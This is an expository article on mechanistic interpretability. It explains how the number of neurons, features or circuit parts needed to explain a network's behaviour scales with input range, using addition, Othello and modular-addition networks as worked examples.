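# How the size of a neural network explanation grows with the range of inputs it covers

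## What is counted, and over which inputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. The people who build the network choose this procedure, but not the method of calculation that results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to recover that method by studying a network's internal workings.

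One can measure the size of an explanation by counting the parts of the network it includes. Suppose a network adds whole numbers from 1 to 100, and researchers find that 50 of its internal units, called neurons, account for nearly everything it does on such sums. If they widen the range to 1,000, the same 50 neurons may still be enough, or the explanation may need 500, or 5,000. The number needed is evidence about whether the network learned one procedure that works for any numbers or a set of special cases that has to grow with the range.

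### Neurons, features, circuits and rules

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in many models, whole numbers up to some limit. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates these lists in a series of steps called layers. Each layer has two stages. Attention copies information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes new values from the list at each position. Both stages add their results to the lists. After the last layer, the network converts the final list at each position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the network's top prediction.

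A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers inside an MLP. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here a₁ is the activation of the first neuron, which changes with the input, and v₁ is a list of numbers that training has fixed. Each neuron responds to some inputs more than others, and when the first neuron is active, it moves the running total in the direction of v₁. Neurons are convenient to count because a researcher can overwrite one activation and leave the others alone.

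Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers count features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activity that represents a property of the input, such as "this number is even". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites the activity as a mixture of a few of them.

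The choice of unit can greatly change the count. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how one language model picks a singular or plural verb. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they counted neuron activations than when they counted entries of the MLP's output vector. They also counted one neuron at two token positions as two units, which another group might not do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, complain that words like "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. The choice of unit affects a growth rate somewhat less than a raw count. If one unit always converts into another at the same ratio, the growth rate is the same in both, but that ratio may change as the range of inputs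 widens.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. Researchers draw it as a graph, with components as nodes and the influence of one component on another as edges. Counting nodes gives a very different total from counting edges. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses a graph of the language model GPT-2 Small with 156 nodes and 32,491 edges.

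A heuristic rule raises the logits of certain answers when the input meets a simple condition. Nikankin and colleagues use the subtraction 226 − 68 as their running example. One neuron in the model they studied becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that interval. These include the correct answer, 158, and thirty other numbers, so further rules about whether an operand is even or what its last digit is have to narrow the choice.

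### Faithfulness

To test whether 50 neurons account for a behaviour, researchers keep those 50 running, neutralise the rest, and measure how well the network still performs. They often neutralise neurons by mean ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its average over many prompts. In an arithmetic task, the average keeps what the prompts have in common and discards which numbers a particular prompt contains. The more obvious method, setting activations to zero, can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the task, because a neuron whose activation is normally around 3 may never be at zero in ordinary use.

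Faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that survives:

F = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

The empty score is the network's score when every component is set to its average. It is subtracted because even in that state the network favours some answers over others, and the circuit should get no credit for that. Nikankin and colleagues compute the score by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit, which gives 1 whenever the network answers correctly. If the empty score is 0.2 and the 50 neurons alone score 0.92, then F = (0.92 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.9, and the explanation is 90% faithful.

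*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the measured faithfulness of the same circuit changes when researchers ablate edges instead of nodes, or substitute activations from another prompt instead of averages. Measured faithfulness also rises with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. This is a problem when researchers widen the range of inputs, because the natural set of prompts to average over widens too. Nikankin and colleagues average over all operands from 0 to 300; if they had stopped at 100, the same neurons would have had different averages. One remedy is to compute the averages once, over the widest range, and use them for every range.

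### Explanation size, operand range and the exponent

Four symbols are enough to state the measurement. Explanation size, S, is the number of parts that an explanation needs to reach a fixed level of faithfulness, with the kind of part always stated. Operand range, n, is the number of values that each input number can take. Domain size, N, is the number of distinct inputs covered. For a task with two operands, each of the n first numbers can meet each of the n second numbers, so N = n². The scaling exponent, α, is the power in the relation S ∝ N^α, and two measurements give an estimate of it:

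α = log(S₂ / S₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

In the opening example, n grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while N grows a hundredfold, from 10,000 sums to 1,000,000.

| Neurons needed at n = 1,000 | Growth in S | α (power of N) | Power of n | Sums per neuron, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 0 | 0 | 200 → 20,000 |
| 500 | 10-fold | 0.5 | 1 | 200 → 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 100-fold | 1 | 2 | 200 → 200 |

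In the middle row, the number of neurons grows with the square root of N, the number of inputs covered, and each neuron handles ten times as many sums as before. A researcher who plots neurons against the largest operand, n, will see a straight line and may call the growth linear, which sounds like memorisation. The bottom row is the only one where each new sum needs as many neurons as the old ones did. To avoid confusing the two kinds of growth, α refers to N unless the text gives it in n. An exponent in n is twice the exponent in N.

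N = n² also holds only if the network is given every pair, and experimenters often leave some out. Nikankin and colleagues drop problems whose answers do not fit in a single token, including all subtractions with a negative result. For subtraction this removes roughly half the pairs at any range, and because that fraction is constant, α does not change. For multiplication, the fraction removed grows with the range. If products may not exceed 1,000, raising the largest operand from 100 to 300 increases the number of usable pairs from about 3,200 to about 5,200, or some 60%, while n² increases ninefold. Using n² as N when fitting α would then give a value far too low.

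### One algorithm or many rules

The measurement is meant to distinguish between two accounts of what a trained network does. In the first, the network runs a general algorithm, a fixed procedure that gives the right output on every input of the task, however large. For example, a child learns column addition by learning the sums of single digits and the rule for carrying. The child can then add longer numbers by applying the same sums and rule to more columns, without learning anything new.

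In the second picture, the network has a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that are each insufficient alone. Each rule raises the scores of certain answers, and the correct answer wins because the rules together raise its score more than those of neighbouring answers. A rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 740, so a wider range needs more rules. How many more depends on how many inputs each rule covers. The extreme case is a lookup table, which lists the output for every input separately, so its size is proportional to N.

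*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) bases its definition on the same contrast. In Choi's terms, a system memorises if its description gets longer as the number of its outputs grows, and it "knows" a domain if its description stays fixed as the number of outputs grows without limit. A multiplication table for the numbers up to 10 has 100 entries and one for the numbers up to 100 has 10,000, but the written procedure for multiplying is the same length for both. Choi's test concerns the limit of an unbounded domain. A real network has a finite number of neurons, and experiments cover a finite range, so researchers can observe only a trend over perhaps two or three powers of ten.

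Even so, the trend makes the "bag of heuristics" description easier to test, because a claim about how fast the bag must grow with the range of inputs can turn out false. Without such a claim, the description excludes almost nothing, since a large enough collection of simple rules can reproduce any behaviour, including column addition.

The difference matters most for inputs that nobody has tested. If 50 neurons implement a general algorithm, checks on sums up to 100 are good evidence about sums up to 1,000, provided the network can represent the larger numbers. But good performance in one region is weak evidence about the next if the neurons implement rules for particular regions. Experiments on the neurons do not by themselves settle which they implement. Joshi and colleagues point out that an ablation establishes an effect on the prompts in the experiment, and that a circuit that holds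 up on those prompts can prove brittle on others.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that knowing a model's mechanism helps predict whether it will answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. In one of their five tasks, a language model judges whether a price falls between two bounds, and the researchers make the prompts unfamiliar by, for instance, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They first locate the activity that carries the key intermediate result on familiar prompts. For a new prompt, they copy that activity into runs on familiar prompts and check whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, they predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. Across the unfamiliar settings, this method improved on earlier ones by about 14% on average, on a standard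 score for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The researchers did not count parts, so their result does not show that a growth rate is a good way to identify the mechanism.

### Within one network and across many

A researcher can widen the range in two ways. One is to take a single trained network and measure S on larger and larger sets of inputs. The resulting within-network curve shows how much of the network's existing machinery comes into use as the range widens. The other is to train a separate network for each range and measure S in each. This gives an across-network curve, which shows how much machinery training builds when the task is larger.

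In recent work, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how explanation size grows with input range within a single network. They asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August, along with ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. In one layer, they selected the neurons whose output aligns strongly with the part of the model's activity that carries the answer. The same cut-off selected 15 neurons for weekdays, 16 for months, 26 for hours and 28 for addition. From weekdays to addition, the number of input combinations grew about a hundredfold, from 98 to 10,000, while the neuron count less than doubled. But the cut-off sets how closely each neuron must align with the answer and doesn't hold faithfulness constant across tasks. With only the 28 neurons active in that layer, accuracy on addition fell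 from 95% to 86%, mostly on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that 28 is too low a count for addition.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained separate networks to do modular addition for many values of n. Modular addition is addition on a clock face with n hours, where the count starts again at zero after n − 1. Using all n² pairs each time, they counted the distinct frequencies in each network. A frequency is how fast a wave-like feature repeats as the number it represents increases. The count rose roughly with the logarithm of n.

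Faithfulness has to stay at the same level along either kind of curve, because the last few percentage points can require more parts than all the rest. When Elimadi tested one version of GPT-2 Small on choosing which of two names should complete a sentence, the circuit needed 512 edges to reach 70% faithfulness, 1,000 to reach 85%, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. (Elimadi replaced activity outside the circuit with values from a prompt in which the names were swapped, rather than with averages as in mean ablation, and tested only a coarse grid of sizes.) A second version, which Elimadi had trained to withstand small disturbances of its input, needed 1,000 edges at 70% and 2,000 at 95%, so the choice of level decides which network appears to have the smaller circuit. The same effect can distort an exponent. If faithfulness slipped from 95% to 85% as the range widened, a network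 like the first could show a flat curve even though the explanation needed to stay at 95% had grown sixteenfold.

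## The growth expected of lookup tables, rule collections and algorithms

A measured exponent is hard to interpret unless we know what exponent a lookup table, a bag of heuristics or an algorithm would produce. For addition, we can work these out with simple arithmetic. Below, each operand runs from 0 to n − 1.

### The cost of a table

Counted in entries, a lookup table has size N, so α is exactly 1. Bits are a more informative unit, because an entry with more possible answers holds more information. Picking out one of M possible answers takes log₂ M bits, so the whole table takes

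S = N · log₂ M bits

A lookup table for adding two whole numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. There are 199 possible sums, so each entry takes about 7.6 bits and the whole table takes about 76,000. For numbers below 1,000, the table has a million entries of about 11 bits each, or 11 million bits in all. The table's size grows 144-fold while the number of entries, N, grows 100-fold, so a power law fitted to these two points would have an exponent of 1.08.

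Addition can also be described by the procedure for adding, which is far shorter than its table. A counting argument proves that almost no other table has a much shorter description. There are M^N ways to fill N entries when each has M possible answers, but fewer than 2^B descriptions shorter than B bits. Setting B to N · log₂ M − 20 shows that fewer than one table in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table. This holds for any description language fixed beforehand.

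A network is closer to an electronic circuit than to a written description, and a circuit's size can grow slightly more slowly. A function that reads b bits and returns one bit has N = 2^b possible inputs, and it can be built from gates that each combine two bits. The information theorist Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the hardest such functions need about N / log₂ N gates, and Oleg Lupanov later proved that no function needs many more. *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005) gives a short proof of the lower bound. The proof translates a circuit of s gates into a program that lists which earlier results each gate combines. Naming one of s results takes about log₂ s bits, so the program takes roughly s · log₂ s bits. There are 2^N possible functions, so some function needs a program of at least N bits, which puts s at about N / log₂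 N. *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) states that the bound applies to nearly all functions.

For the upper bound, the lecture notes *Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* start from a simple construction. One circuit handles the inputs whose last bit is 0, another handles those whose last bit is 1, and five more gates select between them. Repeating the split for every bit gives fewer than 10N gates. Lupanov's construction uses fewer gates because it cuts the table into short pieces, many of which are identical and can share gates.

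Between N = 10,000 and N = 1,000,000, N / log₂ N rises from about 750 to about 50,000, which gives a fitted exponent of 0.91. A lookup table's growth is therefore "roughly linear", with an exponent a little below or above 1 depending on whether one counts gates, entries or bits.

### What memorisation costs a network

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team traced this recall for 1,500 athletes to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those neurons do it. It argued that for pure memorisation, the only complete explanation of this kind is the table written out, with an entry for each athlete. A network generalises by using properties that many inputs share and that are relevant to the answer. Arbitrary facts have no such properties, so there are no meaningful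 intermediate steps to find. Each neuron is a table, with a value of perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network adds these tables up.

This is close to true by definition, since the team defines pure memorisation as a task without useful shared properties. The team also points out that the same description fits any network on a finite set of inputs, including a network that generalises. Finding a table-sized explanation is therefore not evidence of memorisation, which depends on whether a much shorter explanation exists.

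Many tasks combine a rule with memorised exceptions. Most English plurals are formed by adding "s", but some, like "children", have to be memorised. If 2% of the inputs are exceptions at every range, the explanation is one rule plus a list 50 times shorter than the full table, but the list still grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found that toy networks moved from one kind of explanation to the other as the training set grew. Each network had to compress a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. When the training set was small, the compressed examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example. With about 5,000 examples or more, the polygon was a pentagon whose corners stood for five of the 10,000 positions in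 the list, and the network largely ignored the rest. The number of parts in the explanation rose with the number of examples and then fell to five, with no clear pattern in between. Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment and saw the switch only at 20,000 examples. In his runs it came once each position had been non-zero about ten times. A curve that starts out linear across networks may therefore not stay linear.

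*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many bits of a table fit into a network of a given size. The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (mostly weights) on random sequences of tokens. Random data contains no pattern, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. They then measured how many bits the trained model saved when used to compress the data. The saving rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

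Newer measurements give lower rates, but capacity is still proportional to size. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter on random binary sequences, with a scaling exponent of about 1 for both one-layer and twelve-layer models. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter. Differences in training probably explain part of the spread. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite an earlier experiment in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. The relation between capacity and size is consistent enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it in reverse, estimating the undisclosed sizes of models from the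 facts they have stored.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the addition table for n = 1,000 would fill about 3 million parameters, or about 0.04% of Llama-3.1-8B's 8 billion. A model of that size has enough space for a table of three-digit sums, so we can't rule one out on that basis, which is a good reason to look at growth instead.

A network may generalise even when it has room to memorise its training data. Song and Ye found this for modular division, the counterpart of division in clock arithmetic, where some networks generalised straight away although the training table would have fitted comfortably. They link this to speed, because those networks learn the general solution in fewer passes through the data than they need for a random table of the same size. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, by contrast, models began to generalise only when the data exceeded their capacity,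 which suggests that they generalise because they run out of space. For modular division on a 113-hour clock, the training half of the table amounts to about 43,000 bits, which would take about 55,000 parameters to store at Song and Ye's rate of bits per parameter. The smallest networks that handled unseen cases almost perfectly had only slightly fewer parameters, so a total parameter count would hardly have distinguished them from tables.

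### A table that looks small

Counting the wrong parts of a network can make even a pure lookup table seem to grow slowly. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and searched for the narrowest network that could memorise them all. The required width (the length of the list of numbers kept for each token) grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, the attention and MLP stages together had 4,617 parameters, fewer than one for every ten facts.

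The rest of the information was in the embedding table, which stores a starting list of numbers for every token. Each new subject was a new token, so this table grew in proportion to the number of facts, and its share of all parameters rose from 25% to 99%. Across all parameters, the larger networks stored a steady 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, as one would expect of a lookup table. Counting only the parameters in the attention and MLP stages would have shown growth like (log N)², even though the task had no pattern at all. The training procedure also matters, because the same count grew as roughly N^1.5 when Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size.

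The number of neurons can be misleading in a similar way. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that a network storing N arbitrary facts with M possible answers needs parameters in proportion to N · log M, the same growth as the lookup table. But in a layer with as many inputs as neurons, doubling the neurons quadruples the weights. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that when a network computes m features with fewer than m neurons, its parameters take at least on the order of m · log m bits, but the number of neurons may need to grow only slightly faster than √m.

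A lookup table could thus show an exponent near 1/2 on an across-network curve measured in neurons, if the networks get wider as the range grows. The opening example has the same exponent in the case where 50 neurons become 500. Within a single network, the width and the number of weights per neuron are fixed, so the exponent can't be lowered in this way.

Training may not achieve the theoretical saving. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to recognise whether 32 inputs satisfied any rule on a random list, where each rule required four particular inputs to be on. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons in the hidden layer, the networks began making errors when there were about as many rules as neurons. They explain that each rule needs about two neurons with positive weights on all four of its inputs, and a layer can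 fit only a limited number of such combinations. That limit also depends on the number of inputs, so the ratio of one rule per neuron is partly a result of using 32 inputs.

### Three bags of rules for addition

Picture the sums as a square grid, with the first operand along one side and the second along the other. Every rule covers some region of the grid. If each sum falls under k rules and an average rule covers c sums, then counting the pairs of rule and sum in two ways gives S · c = N · k, or

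S = kN / c

So if k stays fixed, the growth of the bag depends on whether the region covered by a rule grows with the grid.

**(a) Boxes.** Each rule covers one box, which is a pair of operand ranges, such as a first operand in the 20s and a second in the 40s. The rule votes for every answer possible in that box, here 60 to 78. With ranges of width w, there are N/w² boxes. Nine more rules, one for each possible remainder when the result is divided by 4 or by 5, are enough to choose among the 19 candidates at any range, because the two remainders repeat together only every 20 numbers. The correct answer gets three votes, one from its box and one for each remainder, and every other number gets at most two.

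For w = 10, the bag has 100 boxes at n = 100, where the table has 10,000 entries. At n = 1,000, it has 10,000 boxes and the table has a million entries. Each box covers 100 sums however large the grid becomes, so the bag is always a hundred times smaller than the table and its exponent is still 1.

**(b) Strips.** In this case each rule covers a range of results, such as 160 to 179, like the result-range rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama. The sums with results in that range form a diagonal strip across the grid, and the strips that cross the middle get longer as the grid widens. Results run up to 2n − 2, so ranges of width w need about 2n/w rules, plus the same nine remainder rules. The number of strips is proportional to n, the square root of N, so α is 1/2. At w = 20 there are 10 strips at n = 100 and 100 at n = 1,000. Adding the nine fixed rules gives totals of 19 and 109,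 and the exponent fitted to those totals is only 0.38. A fixed set of parts lowers the measured exponent until the growing set is much larger.

The ranges could also widen as n grows. If each range is √(2n) wide, and the numbers within it are distinguished by their remainders when divided by √(2n), the bag has about 2√(2n) ranges and remainder classes in total, which gives an exponent of 1/4.

**(c) Remainders only.** Remainders can identify the answer without any ranges. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each whole number below 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) has a different combination of remainders when divided by 2, 3, 5 and 7. For example, 47 + 38 leaves remainders 1, 1, 0 and 1, and 85 is the only number below 210 that matches all four. The number 43 matches three, so it gets fewer votes than 85.

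| Operands below | Primes used | Product | Result classes | Pairs of operand remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 7 | 210 | 17 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 2 to 11 | 2,310 | 28 | 208 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 to 19 | 9,699,690 | 77 | 1,027 |

Each prime p contributes p result classes, one for each possible remainder. As the number of sums covered grows from a million to a trillion, the total number of classes rises from 28 to 77, which gives a fitted exponent of 0.07. In the long run the total grows slightly more slowly than (log N)², and so more slowly than any positive power of N.

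This leaves out the work of finding the result's remainder. For example, if the operands leave remainders 4 and 5 when divided by 7, the result leaves 2. A network that stores such facts one by one needs p² of them for each prime p. The last column of the table gives the totals, which are larger but still grow only as a power of log N.

The model also has to obtain the remainders of the operands. A model that reads 437 as a single token has no digits to calculate with, so it has to store the remainders of every operand separately, in a list of n rows. That list alone has an exponent of 1/2. It would probably be part of the embedding table, where a count of MLP neurons would not include it, as in Basareh and colleagues' networks.

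Bag (c) meets the definition of a bag of heuristics because no rule is sufficient alone and the answer is chosen by vote. Yet it grows almost as slowly as an algorithm, so any theorem that slow growth implies an algorithm has to exclude such bags by assumption. Its practical weakness is that a wrong answer can come within one vote of the right one. With eight primes, the vote can be seven against eight, so the rules have to be more precise than in a bag with few votes.

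### Legal moves in Othello

The board game Othello is an example outside arithmetic. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and a move is legal if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. One can list every way this can happen as a pattern consisting of an empty square, a direction and the number of trapped discs.

A line of L squares contains (L − 1)(L − 2) such patterns, counting both directions. The eight rows and eight columns have 42 each, or 672 together, and the diagonals add 364, for a total of 1,036. Of these, 76 are moves onto the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start, so only 960 can matter in play. Each square can be empty, black or white, so the 1,036 patterns give the legal moves for all 3^64 (about 3.4 × 10^30) colourings of the board, though most of these colourings never arise in a game.

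A board with b squares to a side has (b − 1)(b − 2)(10b − 6)/3 patterns. Going from 8×8 to 10×10 raises the number of patterns from 1,036 to 2,256, while the number of colourings, N, grows by a factor of about 10^17. Since log N is proportional to the number of squares, the list of patterns grows as (log N)^1.5.

OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from the sequence of moves so far, appears to use a list of this sort. Researchers found neurons in three of its middle layers that together detect about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. The patterns cover only the second half of the task, because OthelloGPT is not given the board and first has to work out the colour of each disc from the moves. For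 the first half, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tests rules of a similar form, which specify a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end.

A programmer would instead write one procedure that steps outwards from a square, and reuse it for every square and direction. A transformer can't loop in a single pass, so to check the whole board at once it needs a separate copy of the procedure for each square and direction. In the smallest version, a move is legal for a given square and direction if the next square holds an opponent's disc and either the square after that holds the player's own disc or the same test succeeds from the next square. This takes 336 tests on an 8×8 board and 576 on a 10×10 board, compared with 1,036 and 2,256 patterns. The number of tests grows as log N and the number of patterns as (log N)^1.5, but on the 8×8 board, the only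 size OthelloGPT was trained on, they differ by a factor of three. The tests also have to run one after another, in sequences of up to six, while a network can check all the patterns at once.

### Algorithms, with and without a loop

Column addition has the same two sizes. A table for one column needs 200 entries, one for each of the 100 pairs of digits with and without a carry from the right. A procedure that reuses this table for every column has constant size, so α is 0. If each column needs its own copy, numbers of D digits take 200D entries. Since N = 10^(2D), this equals 100 · log₁₀ N.

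Trained transformers show signs of such copying. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), a model trained on five-digit sums learned each digit of the answer semi-independently, with a separate learning curve for each. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) compares 46 models that differ in digit length and other respects, and finds that the accurate ones share the same basic circuit structure.

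Here are the sizes of all the explanations of addition, without the nine fixed remainder rules of bags (a) and (b):

| Explanation | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | α for very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, entries | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 1 |
| (a) Boxes of width 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| (b) Strips of width 20 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 1/2 |
| (c) Pairs of remainders | 87 | 208 | 1,027 | 0 |
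| Column addition, one copy per digit | 400 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Column addition with a loop | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

It is easy to confuse a small constant with a small exponent when only one range has been measured. At n = 100, the explanation made of boxes is smaller than either form of column addition, so someone judging by size would call the boxes the simpler mechanism. At n = 1,000, there are 10,000 boxes but only 600 entries in the copied algorithm. These two measurements are enough to show the difference in exponents, which are 1 for the boxes and 0.09 for the algorithm.

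It helps much less to separate the algorithm from bag (c). Over the same two ranges, the pairs of remainders have a fitted exponent of 0.19, and the bag stays smaller than the algorithm for operands of up to six digits. The algorithm first becomes smaller at seven digits, where the range covers 10¹⁴ sums and the algorithm has 1,400 entries against the bag's 1,556 pairs.

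## Modular addition networks, where the growth has been measured

The clearest growth curves for trained networks come from modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Every pair of numbers from 0 to n − 1 is a valid input, so the number of inputs N is exactly n². These networks learn a method like bag (c), but the votes for the answer are based on positions on circles instead of remainders.

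### Adding angles

Each number a can be placed on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, where 2π is a full turn (360°) and f is a whole number called the frequency. On a 12-hour clock, n = 12, and f = 1 puts consecutive numbers 30° apart in the usual order. With f = 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart, so 2 and 3 are nearly opposite each other. Adding two numbers means turning through the angle of the first and then the angle of the second. The wrap-around at n needs no extra step, because a full turn ends where it started.

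A network has to do this with neurons. A first-layer neuron typically works with one frequency and receives cos A + cos B, where A and B are the angles of the two operands, each shifted by a fixed amount called a phase. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function. Most of these networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but the algebra is simplest for a neuron that squares its input:

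(cos A + cos B)² = cos² A + cos² B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The network needs the term cos(A + B), which depends on the sum. Other neurons with the same frequency have different phases, so the unwanted terms largely cancel when the output layer adds the neurons' outputs.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether squaring is a reasonable substitute for the ReLU by training a ReLU network with 512 neurons on n = 23, then replacing the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or |x|. It fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with x or x³, neither of which can produce the product of cosines that contains cos(A + B).

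For one frequency, each candidate answer c ends up with a score of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network adds these scores over all its frequencies:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

Here are the scores for 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, with three frequencies:

| Candidate c | f = 1 | f = 3 | f = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
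| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

With f = 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores only 0.13 higher than 1 and 3. With f = 5 alone, the closest wrong answers are 7 and 9, but these score very low at f = 1, so using both frequencies raises the margin to 1. Adding f = 3 raises the margin to 3, although f = 3 alone gives 6 and 10 the same score as 2.

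The frequency f = 3 has only four positions on its circle, so it gives the exact remainder after division by 4, as in bag (c). The other two frequencies show only roughly where on a circle the answer lies. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that lie close together on such a circle an approximate coset, and the whole method an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They expected networks to use frequencies that give exact remainders more often than others, and at n = 66 they found this. But across the 100,000 networks they trained at n = 91 (7 × 13), every frequency appeared about equally often, as it did across 100,000 networks at n = 89, a prime for which no frequency gives exact remainders.

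Several frequencies also help because any single one contributes almost nothing for some pairs of inputs. If both operands have the same phase, cos A + cos B is close to zero whenever the operands are opposite each other on the circle, whatever their sum. Two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others, so the other frequencies can still contribute.

### How many frequencies are enough

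With exact arithmetic, one frequency is enough for any n with which it shares no factor. The correct answer's lead over the nearest wrong answer is then 1 − cos(2π/n), which is about 0.0015 at n = 113 and about a millionth at n = 4,013, shrinking in proportion to 1/N. The number of frequencies strictly required for a correct answer therefore doesn't grow, and any growth must come from keeping the correct answer well ahead. McCracken and colleagues found trained networks with a single frequency, but rarely, and only at extreme training settings.

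Their theorem says how many frequencies give a comfortable lead. Suppose a network uses m frequencies drawn at random, all equally strong. The correct answer then scores m. To have at least a probability ρ that it leads every other answer by more than δm, it is enough that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The logarithm comes from a race between two quantities. A wrong answer at distance d from the correct one is a threat only if it lands near the correct answer on every circle at once, which happens when fd/n is close to a whole number for all m frequencies. Each additional random frequency multiplies the chance of this by roughly √(eδ/π), a fixed factor below 1. There are about n/2 distances to worry about, since d and −d have the same score. The chance that at least one wrong answer comes too close is therefore at most about

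(n/2) · (eδ/π)^(m/2)

Doubling n doubles this risk, and adding a fixed number of frequencies offsets the increase. Setting the risk equal to 1 − ρ and solving for m gives the theorem.

The formula is simplest when δ = π/e³, or about 0.16. Each extra frequency then divides the risk by e, and with ρ = 1/2 the condition becomes m > ln n. The threshold is therefore 4.5 frequencies at n = 89 and 8.3 at n = 4,013. Raising ρ to 99% adds 3.9 frequencies at every n. With ρ = 1/2, requiring a lead of half the maximum score multiplies the threshold by 2.4, to 10.7 and 19.8. McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values of δ and ρ describe real networks, so the theorem predicts logarithmic growth but not the actual number of frequencies.

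The proof is partly heuristic. It replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is accurate for small angles but overstates the lead for larger ones. It also treats the frequencies as independent, while trained networks seem to end up with somewhat better combinations than independent selection would give. At n = 91, for example, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4. Most importantly, the theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, and a network may use more or fewer.

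### Counts in trained networks

To test the prediction, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers for values of n from 7 to 4,013 and MLPs for values from 3 to 4,999. The values included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. They used two kinds of transformer, which earlier researchers had nicknamed Clock and Pizza. A Clock transformer learns where to direct its attention, while a Pizza transformer always spreads it evenly. (Other researchers have since proved bounds on the outputs of Pizza networks without running every input.) All the networks had a trainable embedding. McCracken and colleagues counted the distinct frequencies that each network's neurons used.

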